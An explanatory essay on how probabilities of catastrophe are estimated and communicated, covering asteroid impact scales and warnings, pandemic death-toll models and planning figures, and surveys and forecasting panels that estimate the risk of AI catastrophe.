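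Suppose the line is 100 Earth-widths long, the Earth lies somewhere on it, and every position is equally likely. The chance of impact is then about 1%. New observations shorten the line. If they cut it to 30 Earth-widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to over 3%, and at 10 Earth-widths it would be 10%, even though the asteroid's path has not changed and the astronomers have made no mistake. Usually the line eventually becomes too short to reach the Earth, and the probability collapses within a day or two. If the asteroid really is going to hit, the probability keeps climbing to 100%.

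Reporters see the odds get steadily worse and then an all-clear, and Binzel complained to Rayl that many of them would write that astronomers had blundered. Astronomers' reassurances can also mislead, by making the risk seem smaller than it is. The BS Detector objects to those who said during the 2025 alarm that they expected the probability to fall to zero. At 3%, it should fall to zero 97 times in 100, and the other three times the asteroid hits. The 3% already accounts for the expected fall, so the expectation gives no further reason to relax.

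### Apophis in 2004

Apophis, an asteroid about 335 m across that was initially called 2004 MN4, is the only object to have reached level 4 on the Torino scale. In a statement on 24 December 2004, quoted in *The Adaptive Communication Framework (ACF) for Extraterrestrial Intelligence Discovery* (2025), NASA put the odds against an impact in 2029 at about 60 to 1 and said new data would very probably rule it out. The probability later peaked at 2.7%. The asteroid's Palermo value was around +1, or ten times the background risk, because an impact would release roughly a thousand megatons of energy. On 28 December NASA announced that new observations had excluded an impact in 2029.

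This was an inconclusive test of public communication. Britt pointed out that few people noticed because it happened over the holiday. *The Adaptive Communication Framework* recommends NASA's graduated updates as a model for other announcements, but acknowledges that the updates mainly reached people who already followed science.

Apophis spent a week at level 4, but astronomers took years to rule out all the possible impacts. They did not rule out an impact in 2036 until 2013. New radar observations allowed them to rule out one in 2068 in 2021, according to The Watchers (2025). The asteroid will pass about 31,600 km from Earth on 13 April 2029.

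The next object to rise above level 1 was 2004 VD17, which spent three months at level 2 in 2006. The Space Review published a complaint that risk assessors were arguing about what a 2 meant while nobody explained that the danger would almost certainly go away.

### Who receives a warning, and when

In 2004 no agreed procedure existed for telling governments about an asteroid. In 2013 a United Nations committee endorsed two bodies to fill the gap. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates, collects observations and issues warnings. It had 61 signatories in 28 countries by early 2025, from space agencies to independent astronomers, according to SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group*. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together the space agencies that would have to send a spacecraft. In 2017 its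 members accepted three thresholds, set out in SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat*:

| Action | Probability | Size | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 m | Any |
| Governments start preparing on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 m | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning space missions | Over 1% | Over 50 m | Within 50 years |

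SMPAG calls the 1% figure a compromise between alarming people and warning them too late, and a number that people and governments can understand. Preparation on the ground begins at 10%, because by then astronomers should know the strip of the Earth's surface where the object might fall. The size limit is as low as 20 m because the Chelyabinsk object, at about 18 m, did much more damage than expected. Planning for a mission to inspect or deflect an asteroid can begin at a lower probability and much earlier, because the mission may take decades.

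Unlike the Torino scale, these thresholds account for the time until impact, and the two systems don't quite match. A 15 m object with a 2% chance of hitting would trigger a warning through the United Nations but rate 0 on the Torino scale. A kilometre-wide object with a 0.5% chance would rate 6, the level at which, according to NASA's description, governments might start contingency planning. It would meet none of the three thresholds, so the rules would not require a warning, although astronomers would very likely publicize it anyway.

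### 2024 YR4 in 2025

The new arrangements had their first real use after a telescope in Chile found the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed the Earth. The fullest account is *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA based on 36 interviews and about 900 emails.

Three centres calculate impact probabilities: one at JPL, one at the European Space Agency (ESA), and NEODyS in Italy. All three soon found a chance of about 0.05% that the asteroid would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The Palermo value was above −2, so they checked one another's work before publishing, as their procedure requires. Chesley and colleagues had hoped specialists would use the scale this way. The Torino scale worked less well because the three probabilities, which agreed to within 20%, fell on either side of a boundary between two ratings. The two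 European centres rated the asteroid 1, while JPL rated it 0.

The delay left little time for radar observations, which measure distance so precisely that they can determine an orbit almost at once. Goldstone in California, the only radar then able to observe the asteroid, could have done so until about 29 December, but JPL raised the level to 1 only as that window was closing. Lance Benner, a radar astronomer at JPL, thinks the larger Arecibo telescope, which collapsed in 2020, would probably have ruled out an impact early on.

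In mid-January Davide Farnocchia, who calculates impact probabilities at JPL, estimated a 70% chance that the asteroid's probability of impact would pass 1%. NASA's planetary defence officials therefore knew about two weeks ahead that they would probably have to issue a warning. On 27 January all three centres agreed that the probability had passed 1%, and the asteroid rose from level 1 to level 3 on the Torino scale. NASA told other federal agencies the next evening, after some difficulty finding out whom to contact in the week-old administration.

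On 29 January, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the probability of impact at 1.3% and the asteroid's likely size at 40 to 90 m. An impact could cause blast damage up to 50 km away, somewhere along a band from the eastern Pacific across South America and Africa to South Asia. IAWN wrote that by April the probability could rise to "a couple tens of percent" or, more likely, fall below 1%. The notice was the first of its kind outside an exercise, and the United Nations sent it to member states the next day.

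If the asteroid was more than 50 m across, it now met the threshold for planning a space mission. SMPAG met on 5 February and decided that specific recommendations were premature. The thresholds are guidance, and waiting until the asteroid faded from view in the spring would lose little time. The decision was sensible, but it means that meeting the threshold obliged the space agencies only to consider whether to plan a mission.

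The probability peaked on 18 February at 3.1% by JPL's calculation, 2.8% by ESA's and 2.3% by NEODyS's. JPL's peak estimate included just two new position measurements. Two days later the figure was well below 1%, and on 24 February IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put it at 0.004%.

The observations that cleared the Earth left a chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon. That chance later stood at 4.3%, higher than the Earth's had ever been, and debris from a lunar impact could have endangered satellites. The Torino scale had no level for this risk because it covers only impacts on the Earth. Astronomers had expected to wait until 2028 to observe the asteroid again, but a team found two brief opportunities to use the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026. With those observations, NASA (2026) ruled out a lunar impact and predicted that the asteroid would pass 21,200 km above the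 Moon's surface.

### Proposals to mend or replace the scale

Mulligan and Chapman suggested that astronomers quietly redefine the Torino level as the Palermo value plus 2.5, rounded to the nearest whole number. The public would still see a scale from 0 to 10, but the level would now also depend on the time to impact. For 2024 YR4 at its peak, the formula gives 2.3, which rounds to 2. Under the scale's present wording, the change would have moved the asteroid from a level that merits officials' attention to one that gives the public no cause for concern.

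Each level of the BS Detector would represent a tenfold rise in expected energy, starting at 0.01 megatons. A 3 km asteroid with a one in a thousand chance of hitting now rates only 2 on the Torino scale, but would rate about 6 on this one. Chesley and colleagues had already noted that the Torino scale understates very large impacts and overstates small ones relative to their expected energy. However, 999 out of 1,000 such asteroids rated 6 would turn out to be harmless, and the new scale still leaves out the date of the possible impact.

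Neither proposal accounts for where the object would come down. *Population Vulnerability Models for Asteroid Impact Risk Assessment* (2017) points out that the same impact would do far more harm near a large city than in a desert, and offers a method for including location and the people exposed. This method would suit emergency planners, but it would have been hard to use in public in early 2025, when the band of possible impact sites crossed several continents and NASA was asking other organisations not to publish maps of it.

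### Did the scales make warnings credible?

The response to 2024 YR4 went much better than those of 1998 and 2002. Three centres published similar probabilities, officials received the warning through a channel agreed in advance, and the astronomers withdrew it as openly as they had issued it. The scale was only part of the reason, because by then astronomers also had cross-checks between centres, the United Nations network and far better telescopes. The centres' agreement is good evidence that the calculations were correct, but weaker evidence that the orbit was right, since all three used the same observations.

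It is easier to show that officials trusted the warnings than that the public did. NASA and ESA worked hard on their message, and ESA advised its European partners to point out that a 1% chance of impact was also a 99% chance of a miss. Even so, Salon reported that the odds had "fluctuated", which made it sound as though the astronomers kept changing their minds.

*Negotiating uncertainty* (Mellor, 2010), a study of asteroid scientists and the news media, is more critical of the scientists. Mellor argues that they responded to uncertainty with quantitative risk assessments, even where these did not apply or could mislead, and that they tried to control how the media presented the subject. They feared that the coverage undermined their authority, although journalists mostly accepted their framing. The 2025 advice on messaging and maps shows that part of this still holds. But the criticism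 of misused numbers applies better to the comparisons with air crashes than to 2024 YR4, whose impact probability came from an orbit that anyone with the observations could recalculate.

So far, only Apophis and 2024 YR4 have gone above level 2 on the Torino scale. If their peak impact probabilities were exactly right, there was a 94% chance that both would miss, so the two misses are almost no evidence of whether the percentages were accurate. The method is better supported by astronomers' correct predictions, some hours ahead, of impacts by several objects a few metres across, beginning with 2008 TC3.

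Warnings will soon be more common. Borzych expects the Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile and a NASA space telescope, launching no earlier than September 2027, to find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as present surveys do. Asteroids now reach level 1 on the Torino scale two or three times a year, and the Planetary Society already compares the headlines about them to the boy who cried wolf. The officials who responded promptly in January 2025 had never received such a warning.

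## What did pandemic models give governments, and when did the numbers fail?

Astronomers can usually find out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth by observing it for longer. Epidemiologists can't do this for the next pandemic, because the virus that will cause it may not exist yet. Unlike an asteroid's path, an epidemic's toll depends heavily on what people do, and people may change their behaviour because of a forecast.

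Pandemic modellers give governments estimates of the yearly chance that a pandemic of a given size begins, the number of people who would die in an assumed scenario, and the effect of a countermeasure such as vaccination or school closures. Officials and journalists have often mistaken a scenario's death toll for a forecast.

### From infections to deaths

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. Modellers call it R₀ at the start of an epidemic, when nobody is immune. The epidemic grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The attack rate is the share of the population that catches the disease over the whole epidemic, although some studies count only those who fall ill. The fatality rate is the share of these cases that end in death.

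In the simplest model, everyone mixes at random and nothing interrupts the spread. The attack rate A then satisfies this equation:

A = 1 − e^(−R₀ × A)

Suppose a virus with an R₀ of 1.5 reaches a country of 60 million people and kills 0.3% of those it infects.

- The attack rate is 58%, or about 35 million infections.
- 35 million × 0.003 ≈ 105,000 deaths.
- If people reduce their contacts enough to lower the reproduction number to 1.2 throughout, the attack rate falls to 31% and the toll to about 56,000.
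- If such a virus arrives once in 50 years on average, the expected annual loss without countermeasures is about 2,100 deaths.

Reducing transmission by a fifth prevents nearly half the deaths, so a projected death toll means little unless the modellers also state how they assume people will behave.

The fatality rate is especially hard to estimate early in an outbreak, because doctors see the sickest patients first. In 2004 the medical researcher Henry Niman said that a pandemic could conceivably kill a billion people if H5N1 bird flu kept killing 72% of patients with confirmed infections. Klaus Stöhr, head of the World Health Organization (WHO) influenza programme, rejected the figure because milder cases had probably gone undetected, according to CIDRAP's *Scale of flu pandemic not predictable, WHO says* (2004).

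### An American estimate from 1999

Meltzer, Cox and Fukuda (1999), in *The economic impact of pandemic influenza in the United States*, assumed attack rates (the share of people who become ill) of 15% to 35%. They did not model transmission, because they thought too little was known about it. A computer repeatedly drew rates of death and hospital admission at random from ranges based on earlier pandemics and epidemics.

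At an attack rate of 15%, the average result was 89,000 American deaths, with 90% of the runs falling between 55,000 and 122,000. At 35%, the average was 207,000, with a range from 127,000 to 285,000. The economic cost ran from $71.3 billion to $166.5 billion in 1995 dollars. Lost lives, which the team valued by future earnings, made up about 83% of the cost. The total left out wider disruption, such as food shortages if too many lorry drivers fell ill at once.

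The study also estimated that vaccinating every age group would save society money at $21 a person. At $62 a person, with an attack rate below 25%, vaccinating healthy people would cost more than it saved. People over 65 were the first priority for vaccination if the government wanted to protect those most likely to die, and the last if it wanted the largest economic return.

Meltzer and colleagues estimated how much to spend each year on preparing by multiplying the net return from vaccination by the yearly probability of a pandemic, as an insurer would. Their estimates ranged from $48 million to $2.184 billion and depended most on the probability, which they had to assume. They warned that nobody could say with any certainty how likely a pandemic was or how many people it would affect. They cited the swine flu scare of 1976, when American officials had to judge whether a pandemic was probable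 or only possible. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but no pandemic occurred.

The health department used the estimate anyway, and its August 2004 pandemic plan included the upper figure of 207,000 deaths. CIDRAP calculated that the same death rate would mean about 4.4 million deaths worldwide.

### Five million deaths or 150 million

At a press conference in New York on 29 September 2005, David Nabarro, the newly appointed United Nations coordinator for avian and human influenza, declined to predict a number of deaths. He then said that the range could be "anything from 5 to 150 million", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by UN System Senior Coordinator for Avian, Human Influenza* (2005). He added that preparation over the next few months would help determine which end of that range the death toll would be closer to.

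Fox News reported that WHO received a deluge of inquiries. WHO spokesman Dick Thompson told journalists in Geneva the next day that Nabarro had given the range of expert opinion and that "all of this was guess work". WHO was advising countries to prepare for 2 million to 7.4 million deaths, which Thompson described as the estimate for the mildest pandemic, according to UN Geneva's *Regular Press Briefing by the Information Service* (2005). The Irish Times ran the headline *WHO dismisses claim flu pandemic could kill 150m*.

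The two ranges reflect different past pandemics. *Ten things you need to know about pandemic influenza* says that WHO based its estimate on the comparatively mild pandemic of 1957, and calls the estimate a "useful and plausible planning target". Nabarro did not explain the 150 million at the press conference, but it roughly matches the death rate of the 1918 pandemic. If that pandemic killed 40 to 50 million of the world's 1.83 billion people, the same rate in 2005 would have meant 140 to 180 million deaths.

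Estimates of how many people a repeat of the 1918 flu pandemic would kill vary widely. Minkel, in *A Flu Pandemic Today Could Kill As Many As 80 Million People*, reported an estimate of at least 62 million deaths, based on a new count of the dead in different countries. Another estimate, for the 2015 population, was 21 to 33 million. Modern medicine explains part of the difference, and historians still disagree about how many people died in 1918.

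WHO had already faced this problem in December 2004, when its regional director spoke of up to 100 million deaths. It said nobody could confidently narrow the range before a pandemic began. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, replied that planners needed figures for both a mild and a serious pandemic. He also thought the estimate of 2 to 7 million deaths was unrealistically low, since ordinary flu killed about 1.8 million people every two years. Nabarro gave a similar reason for the wide range, telling The Irish Times that people should prepare for both the mildest and the worst outcomes.

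Governments funded flu preparations despite this very public disagreement. RFE/RL's *Concern Mounts Over Possible Flu Pandemic* (2005) reported within a week that the US Senate had added $3.9 billion for them to a defence bill, after health officials gave a closed briefing. When donors met in Beijing in January 2006, the World Bank's president, Wolfowitz (2006), asked them for $1.2 to $1.4 billion over three years in his *Remarks to the International Pledging Conference on Avian and Human Influenza*, and told them that nobody could know whether H5N1 would cause a pandemic. They pledged $1.9 billion, a total the European Commission (2006) confirmed. Almost $1 billion was in grants and about $900 million in loans, according to CIDRAP's *$1.9 billion pledged for global avian flu battle* (2006).

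The World Bank had based its request on the cost of specific measures, such as killing infected flocks and compensating farmers. Even the lowest estimate of 5 million deaths justified that cost, so the donors didn't need to choose between it and the estimate of 150 million. The Bank also estimated that a year-long pandemic could cost the world economy up to $800 billion, according to The Daily Star's *World pledges $1.9 billion to fight bird flu* (2006). It's hard to know how much these figures influenced the donors, because bird flu had already killed 79 people and caused more than $10 billion in losses, and American politicians had just faced severe criticism for their response to Hurricane Katrina.

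### How often do pandemics happen?

Economists later estimated the probability that Meltzer and colleagues had lacked. In *Pandemic risk*, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018) used a tool from insurance called an exceedance curve, which gives the yearly chance of an event at least as severe as any chosen level. The area under the curve is the average loss per year. For influenza, they estimated an average of 0.98 deaths a year per 10,000 people, or about 720,000 worldwide, with severe pandemics accounting for 95% of those deaths.

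Fan and colleagues put the expected annual loss at about $500 billion, or 0.6% of global income. Only about $80 billion of that was lost income. The rest was the money value they placed on lives lost, based on studies of how much people will pay or accept for small changes in their risk of death. They admit that this method is controversial, but without it the deaths would count only as lost income. They also compared the loss with that from climate change, which they quote as 0.2% to 2% of global income, and this gave finance ministries a way to rank the two.

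Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, compiled historical records of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They left out later ones because vaccines and drugs had changed how epidemics end. They measured each epidemic's intensity as deaths per year as a share of the world's population, and found that the chance of an epidemic falls only slowly as intensity rises. They combined this pattern with the number of epidemics that began between 2000 and 2019.

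Marani and colleagues originally calculated that an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 should come every 59 years on average, and one like the 1918 flu every 400 years. *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) revised these figures to 129 and about 879 years. It also lowered the estimated chance of living through a severe pandemic in a 100-year life from 38% to 17%, although the summary at the front of the corrected article still gives 38%.

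Marani and colleagues calculated that lifetime figure for an epidemic eight times as intense as COVID-19 was, which is their estimate of how intense it might have been without lockdowns and other restrictions. The summary instead applies the figure to "pandemics similar to COVID-19". For an epidemic as intense as COVID actually was, the corrected interval implies a lifetime chance of about 54%.

The most detailed recent estimate of future pandemic deaths comes from *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a 2025 chapter by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues. They argue that history contains too few severe pandemics to estimate their frequency directly. Their computer model simulates the next year 100,000 times, starting outbreaks of respiratory viruses and spreading them through a world with air travel, health systems and government responses. In these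 simulations, respiratory pandemics cause an average of 2.5 million deaths a year, about 1.6 million of them from influenza and most of the rest from new coronaviruses. Events with more than 50 million deaths make up 1.4% of the simulated outbreaks but cause 68% of the deaths.

Madhav and colleagues put the yearly chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID at 2% to 3%. They give COVID's toll as the 6.5 million deaths that countries had reported by the end of 2022. But in their results, an event with more than 8 million deaths has a yearly chance of 4.5%, and a 2% to 3% chance corresponds to roughly 20 to 35 million deaths. Their estimate for COVID therefore fits these results only if COVID killed several times as many people as countries reported. That is plausible, since WHO estimated 14.8 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, when countries reported 5.4 million COVID deaths.

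Fortune (2023) reported a rival estimate from the forecasting company Airfinity, which put the chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID at 27.5% by 2033. Converted to yearly chances, the estimates compare as follows:

| Estimate | What counts as a COVID-like pandemic | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Marani and colleagues, original | As many deaths per year, relative to population | 1.7% |
| Marani and colleagues, corrected | As many deaths per year, relative to population | 0.8% |
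| Madhav and colleagues | As many deaths in total | 2% to 3% |
| Airfinity | As deadly | About 3.2% |

The highest estimate is four times the lowest current one. That is fairly close for events this rare, and part of the gap comes from different definitions. There are also fewer independent estimates than press coverage suggests. Devex reported the company Metabiota's estimate of a 47% to 57% chance within 25 years. The Center for Global Development calls the risk over 25 years a coin flip, and The Independent quotes a doctor citing the Center. All three figures come from one family of simulations, which Ginkgo, the company behind the 2025 chapter, took over from Metabiota.

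Madhav and colleagues think that governments neglect pandemics partly because they lack such probabilities. Donors to the Beijing pledges paid without one, which is a reason not to give this explanation too much weight. A probability may be more useful between scares, when a finance ministry has to decide whether to keep paying. Madhav and colleagues give no error margins for their yearly average, because the margins would reflect only the sampling of simulated years and would look falsely precise. Their model leaves out laboratory accidents, deliberate attacks and unknown pathogens, so they present the average as a lower bound.

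### The phases of 2009

WHO announced influenza pandemics using its own six-phase scale. Phase 5 meant sustained outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region, and phase 6 meant sustained outbreaks in another region as well. Neither phase depended on how many people were dying, whereas a Torino level accounts for the damage an impact would do.

On 11 June 2009 WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, declared phase 6 for a new H1N1 virus, known as swine flu. It had killed 144 people with confirmed infections by then. Some governments had signed pandemic vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6, so the declaration committed them to large purchases. Most people who caught the virus recovered quickly, and several countries ended up with millions of unused doses.

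Critics accused WHO of exaggeration. They pointed out that a page on its website had described a pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" until that spring, when WHO removed the phrase weeks before declaring one. In 2010 a report to the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly accused WHO of wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear. The BMJ, a medical journal, reported that some experts who had helped write WHO's earlier guidance had taken fees from drug companies.

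WHO replied that the removed phrase had never been part of the formal definition, and that Chan had said publicly in June that the pandemic looked moderate. WHO also had a scientific reason to be careful about severity. It can change between waves, so a rating given in June 2009 might have needed raising in the autumn. The 1918 pandemic, as WHO noted in its guidance, began mildly and came back far deadlier within six months, while the 1968 pandemic stayed mild in most countries.

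In 2011, an independent committee that reviewed WHO's response found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced its decisions. But it criticised WHO for making the phases needlessly complicated and for having no consistent way to measure severity. That verdict seems right. WHO could have published a provisional severity rating and revised it, as astronomers do with a Torino level. WHO later began assessing severity separately and stopped tying countries' actions to its global phases.

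The planning figures of 2005 were no more accurate. Researchers later estimated that the virus killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, many times the 18,500 laboratory-confirmed deaths. Even the upper estimate is less than a third of Thompson's lower figure for the mildest possible pandemic, which was 2 million deaths.

### Britain's reasonable worst case

The British government plans for emergencies using a "reasonable worst case", a severe but plausible version of an event rather than the one experts think most likely. Hospitals and councils use it to work out how much they should be able to cope with.

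In July 2009 the UK government published a reasonable worst case of 65,000 British deaths from swine flu, and newspapers put the number in their headlines. By October officials had lowered the worst case to 1,000. The final count was 457. In 2011 the House of Commons science committee urged the government to publish the most probable scenario too, so that the public would not mistake the worst case for a prediction.

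The UK government's 2011 influenza strategy assumed that up to half the population might fall ill and up to 2.5% of those might die, which would mean up to 750,000 deaths among 60 million people. Local planners were told to prepare for 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths, possibly within 15 weeks. The 2017 National Risk Register, the public list of dangers to the country, kept 750,000 as the upper figure for pandemic influenza. It put the toll from an outbreak of any other new infectious disease at up to 100 deaths.

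COVID-19 fell into the second category. The official COVID-19 inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, concluded in July 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The country had a large stockpile of antiviral drugs for influenza, which did not work against a coronavirus, and no plan for national testing and contact tracing.

It was reasonable to worry most about influenza. Fan and colleagues had concluded two years before COVID that preparations should focus on it, and Madhav and colleagues still attribute nearly twice as many expected deaths to influenza as to coronaviruses. The mistake was to plan in detail for the most likely cause of a pandemic and hardly at all for the second most likely. Some of the flu preparations were useful in 2020, such as the stockpile of masks, gloves and aprons, though it was too small and held no gowns.

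The inquiry also found that planners had treated the worst-case toll as something to cope with, by finding hospital beds and mortuary space, and had given too little thought to stopping the spread. They had no estimate of how much countermeasures could reduce that toll. Planning for a better-chosen virus would not have fixed this. The inquiry recommended replacing the single worst case with a wider range of scenarios.

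### Imperial College's Report 9

Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published their ninth report on COVID-19 on 16 March 2020. They adapted a simulation they had built years earlier for influenza, in which people spread the virus at home, at work, at school and in the wider community. Their main assumptions were an R₀ of 2.4 and a death rate of 0.9% among those infected.

Report 9 estimated that without any control measures or change in behaviour, a scenario it called "unlikely", 81% of people would catch the virus, and about 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. The simple equation above gives an attack rate of 88% for the same R₀. The report's purpose was to compare policies. Isolating the sick and shielding the old might halve the deaths, but that would still leave about 250,000 dead in Great Britain and demand for intensive care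 at many times capacity. School closures and distancing for the whole population, repeated whenever admissions rose, reduced simulated deaths to tens of thousands or fewer.

Newspapers led with the figure of 510,000 deaths. On 25 March, two days after the prime minister announced a lockdown, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that British deaths would probably stay below 20,000. Critics accused him of abandoning the earlier figure. He replied that the estimates of the virus's lethality had not changed, and that the new figure was lower because the country had adopted the strict measures. The 20,000 was a real forecast, and it was wrong, since Britain had recorded about 40,000 deaths by early June.

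It is fair to defend the 510,000 as a conditional estimate, but no death count can show whether it was right, because no country carried on as normal. Researchers can test only the assumptions behind it. The most important was the death rate among infected people, and later evidence supported it. In the summer of 2020 another Imperial team tested more than 100,000 people in England for antibodies and estimated a rate of about 0.9%. Modellers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, using different software, estimated about 350,000 British deaths without countermeasures. Both modelling teams relied on much of the same early data from China, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent.

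A better criticism is that comparing lockdown with doing nothing ignores voluntary caution. People who are frightened of a virus stay at home without an order, as many did in Sweden, which never imposed a general lockdown. Subtracting the actual toll from 510,000 and crediting the difference to government orders therefore overstates what the orders achieved. Report 9 stated its assumption that people would not change their behaviour spontaneously, but politicians had no estimate of the toll under voluntary caution to compare with the 510,000.

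The program was also unavailable for outside checks until the lockdown had been in force for weeks. Ferguson admitted that it consisted of thousands of lines of undocumented code, and the team released a tidied version only in late April. Stephen Eglen, a computational scientist at Cambridge, ran that version and reproduced the main results in June. Other researchers showed in 2021 that modest uncertainty in the program's inputs produced much greater uncertainty in its death tolls.

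### The health regulations and the Pandemic Agreement

After COVID, governments changed international law on pandemics twice, and neither change was based on a probability. In June 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks, and in May 2025 they adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement.

The amended regulations create a new level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". WHO's director-general can declare one when a disease requires a coordinated international response and is doing, or is at "high risk" of doing, three things: spreading widely between countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. The regulations don't define "high risk" as a percentage or set a minimum number of deaths. But unlike the 2009 phases, the definition covers severity as well as spread.

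Under the Pandemic Agreement, participating manufacturers are to make 20% of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO in a pandemic emergency, at least half of that as a donation. Governments settled these shares by bargaining and left the detailed rules to an annex. The shares do not depend on how likely a pandemic is or how many people it might kill.

Estimates of pandemic frequency may still have helped persuade some of the officials involved, but COVID was a stronger argument than any model. Cost estimates had a clearer role in raising money. In 2022 WHO and the World Bank told the G20 governments that preparing properly would cost about $31 billion a year, roughly $10 billion more than countries and donors were spending. The G20 backed a new Pandemic Fund that September. As in Beijing, donors had a cost estimate and gave money without agreeing on the odds of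 a pandemic.

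## How are probabilities of AI catastrophe produced, and how far apart are they?

Researchers get probabilities of AI catastrophe by asking people for them, and lately by asking AI models. They have no past AI catastrophes to count, as epidemiologists have past pandemics, and nobody has a tested model of how one would unfold. Some well-known figures come from one person's remark, such as the more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans", reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Others come from studies that ask many respondents the same written question.

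Typical answers in those studies range from 0.0001% to 70%. Both figures came from superforecasters, generalist forecasters with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions. In 2022, the typical superforecaster gave a 0.0001% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2030. In 2026, the typical superforecaster gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050.

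### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2022 AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. About 17% replied, or 738 people. In one question, AI Impacts asked them how likely advances in AI were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with authors from six conferences and journals. 2,778 people replied, a response rate of about 15%. Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, and 1,321 answered the one about extinction or disempowerment. Their median answer was again 5%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%.

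The mean is more than three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. A journalist could report either figure as what AI researchers think, but neither measures how widely they disagreed when answering the same question.

### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats to humanity, including about 30 AI specialists. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams in which they wrote out their reasons, argued and revised their forecasts. The institute paid bonuses for both accuracy and persuasive reasons.

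Nobody in 2022 could check a forecast for 2100, so the Forecasting Research Institute rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would forecast. There is some evidence that people who are good at this also forecast events well over short periods. Nobody knows whether this holds over decades, and the method may reward people for conforming to the group. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source.

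The tournament had much clearer definitions than the AI Impacts surveys. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that forecasters answered separate questions about extinction and about a global catastrophe, defined as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Humanity counted as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left.

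The AI experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Their medians for a global catastrophe caused by AI by the same date were 12% and 2.13%. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Some complained afterwards that others had answered carelessly, for example by giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

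In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, whom it chose because they disagreed strongly. In this "adversarial collaboration", the two sides worked together to find out why they disagreed. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts, and nine of the 11 "sceptics" were superforecasters. They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. After eight weeks the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%.

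### The panels of 2025 and 2026

The institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month for three years. The experts include computer scientists, economists and people in the technology industry. The panel's ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and used almost the same definition of a global catastrophe as the tournament.

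LEAP also asked how the speed of AI progress would change the answer. In its slow scenario for 2030, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In its rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Without either assumption, the median was 5%. In their written reasons, pessimists and optimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

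*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey covered 24 risks, from loss of privacy to AI-assisted weapons, and each expert rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years.

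The highest figure was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. The experts' mean probability of catastrophic harm from this risk was 21.5% if governments and companies took no new measures, and 12% if they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the public, leads with the finding that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. These chances can't be added together, because one disaster could fall under several categories. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it was that at least one of the 24 risks would become catastrophic.

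### Asking the machines

The Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts by AI models in September 2026, in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). AIRO uses four leading models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Every week each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The institute then takes the median of the four models' forecasts.

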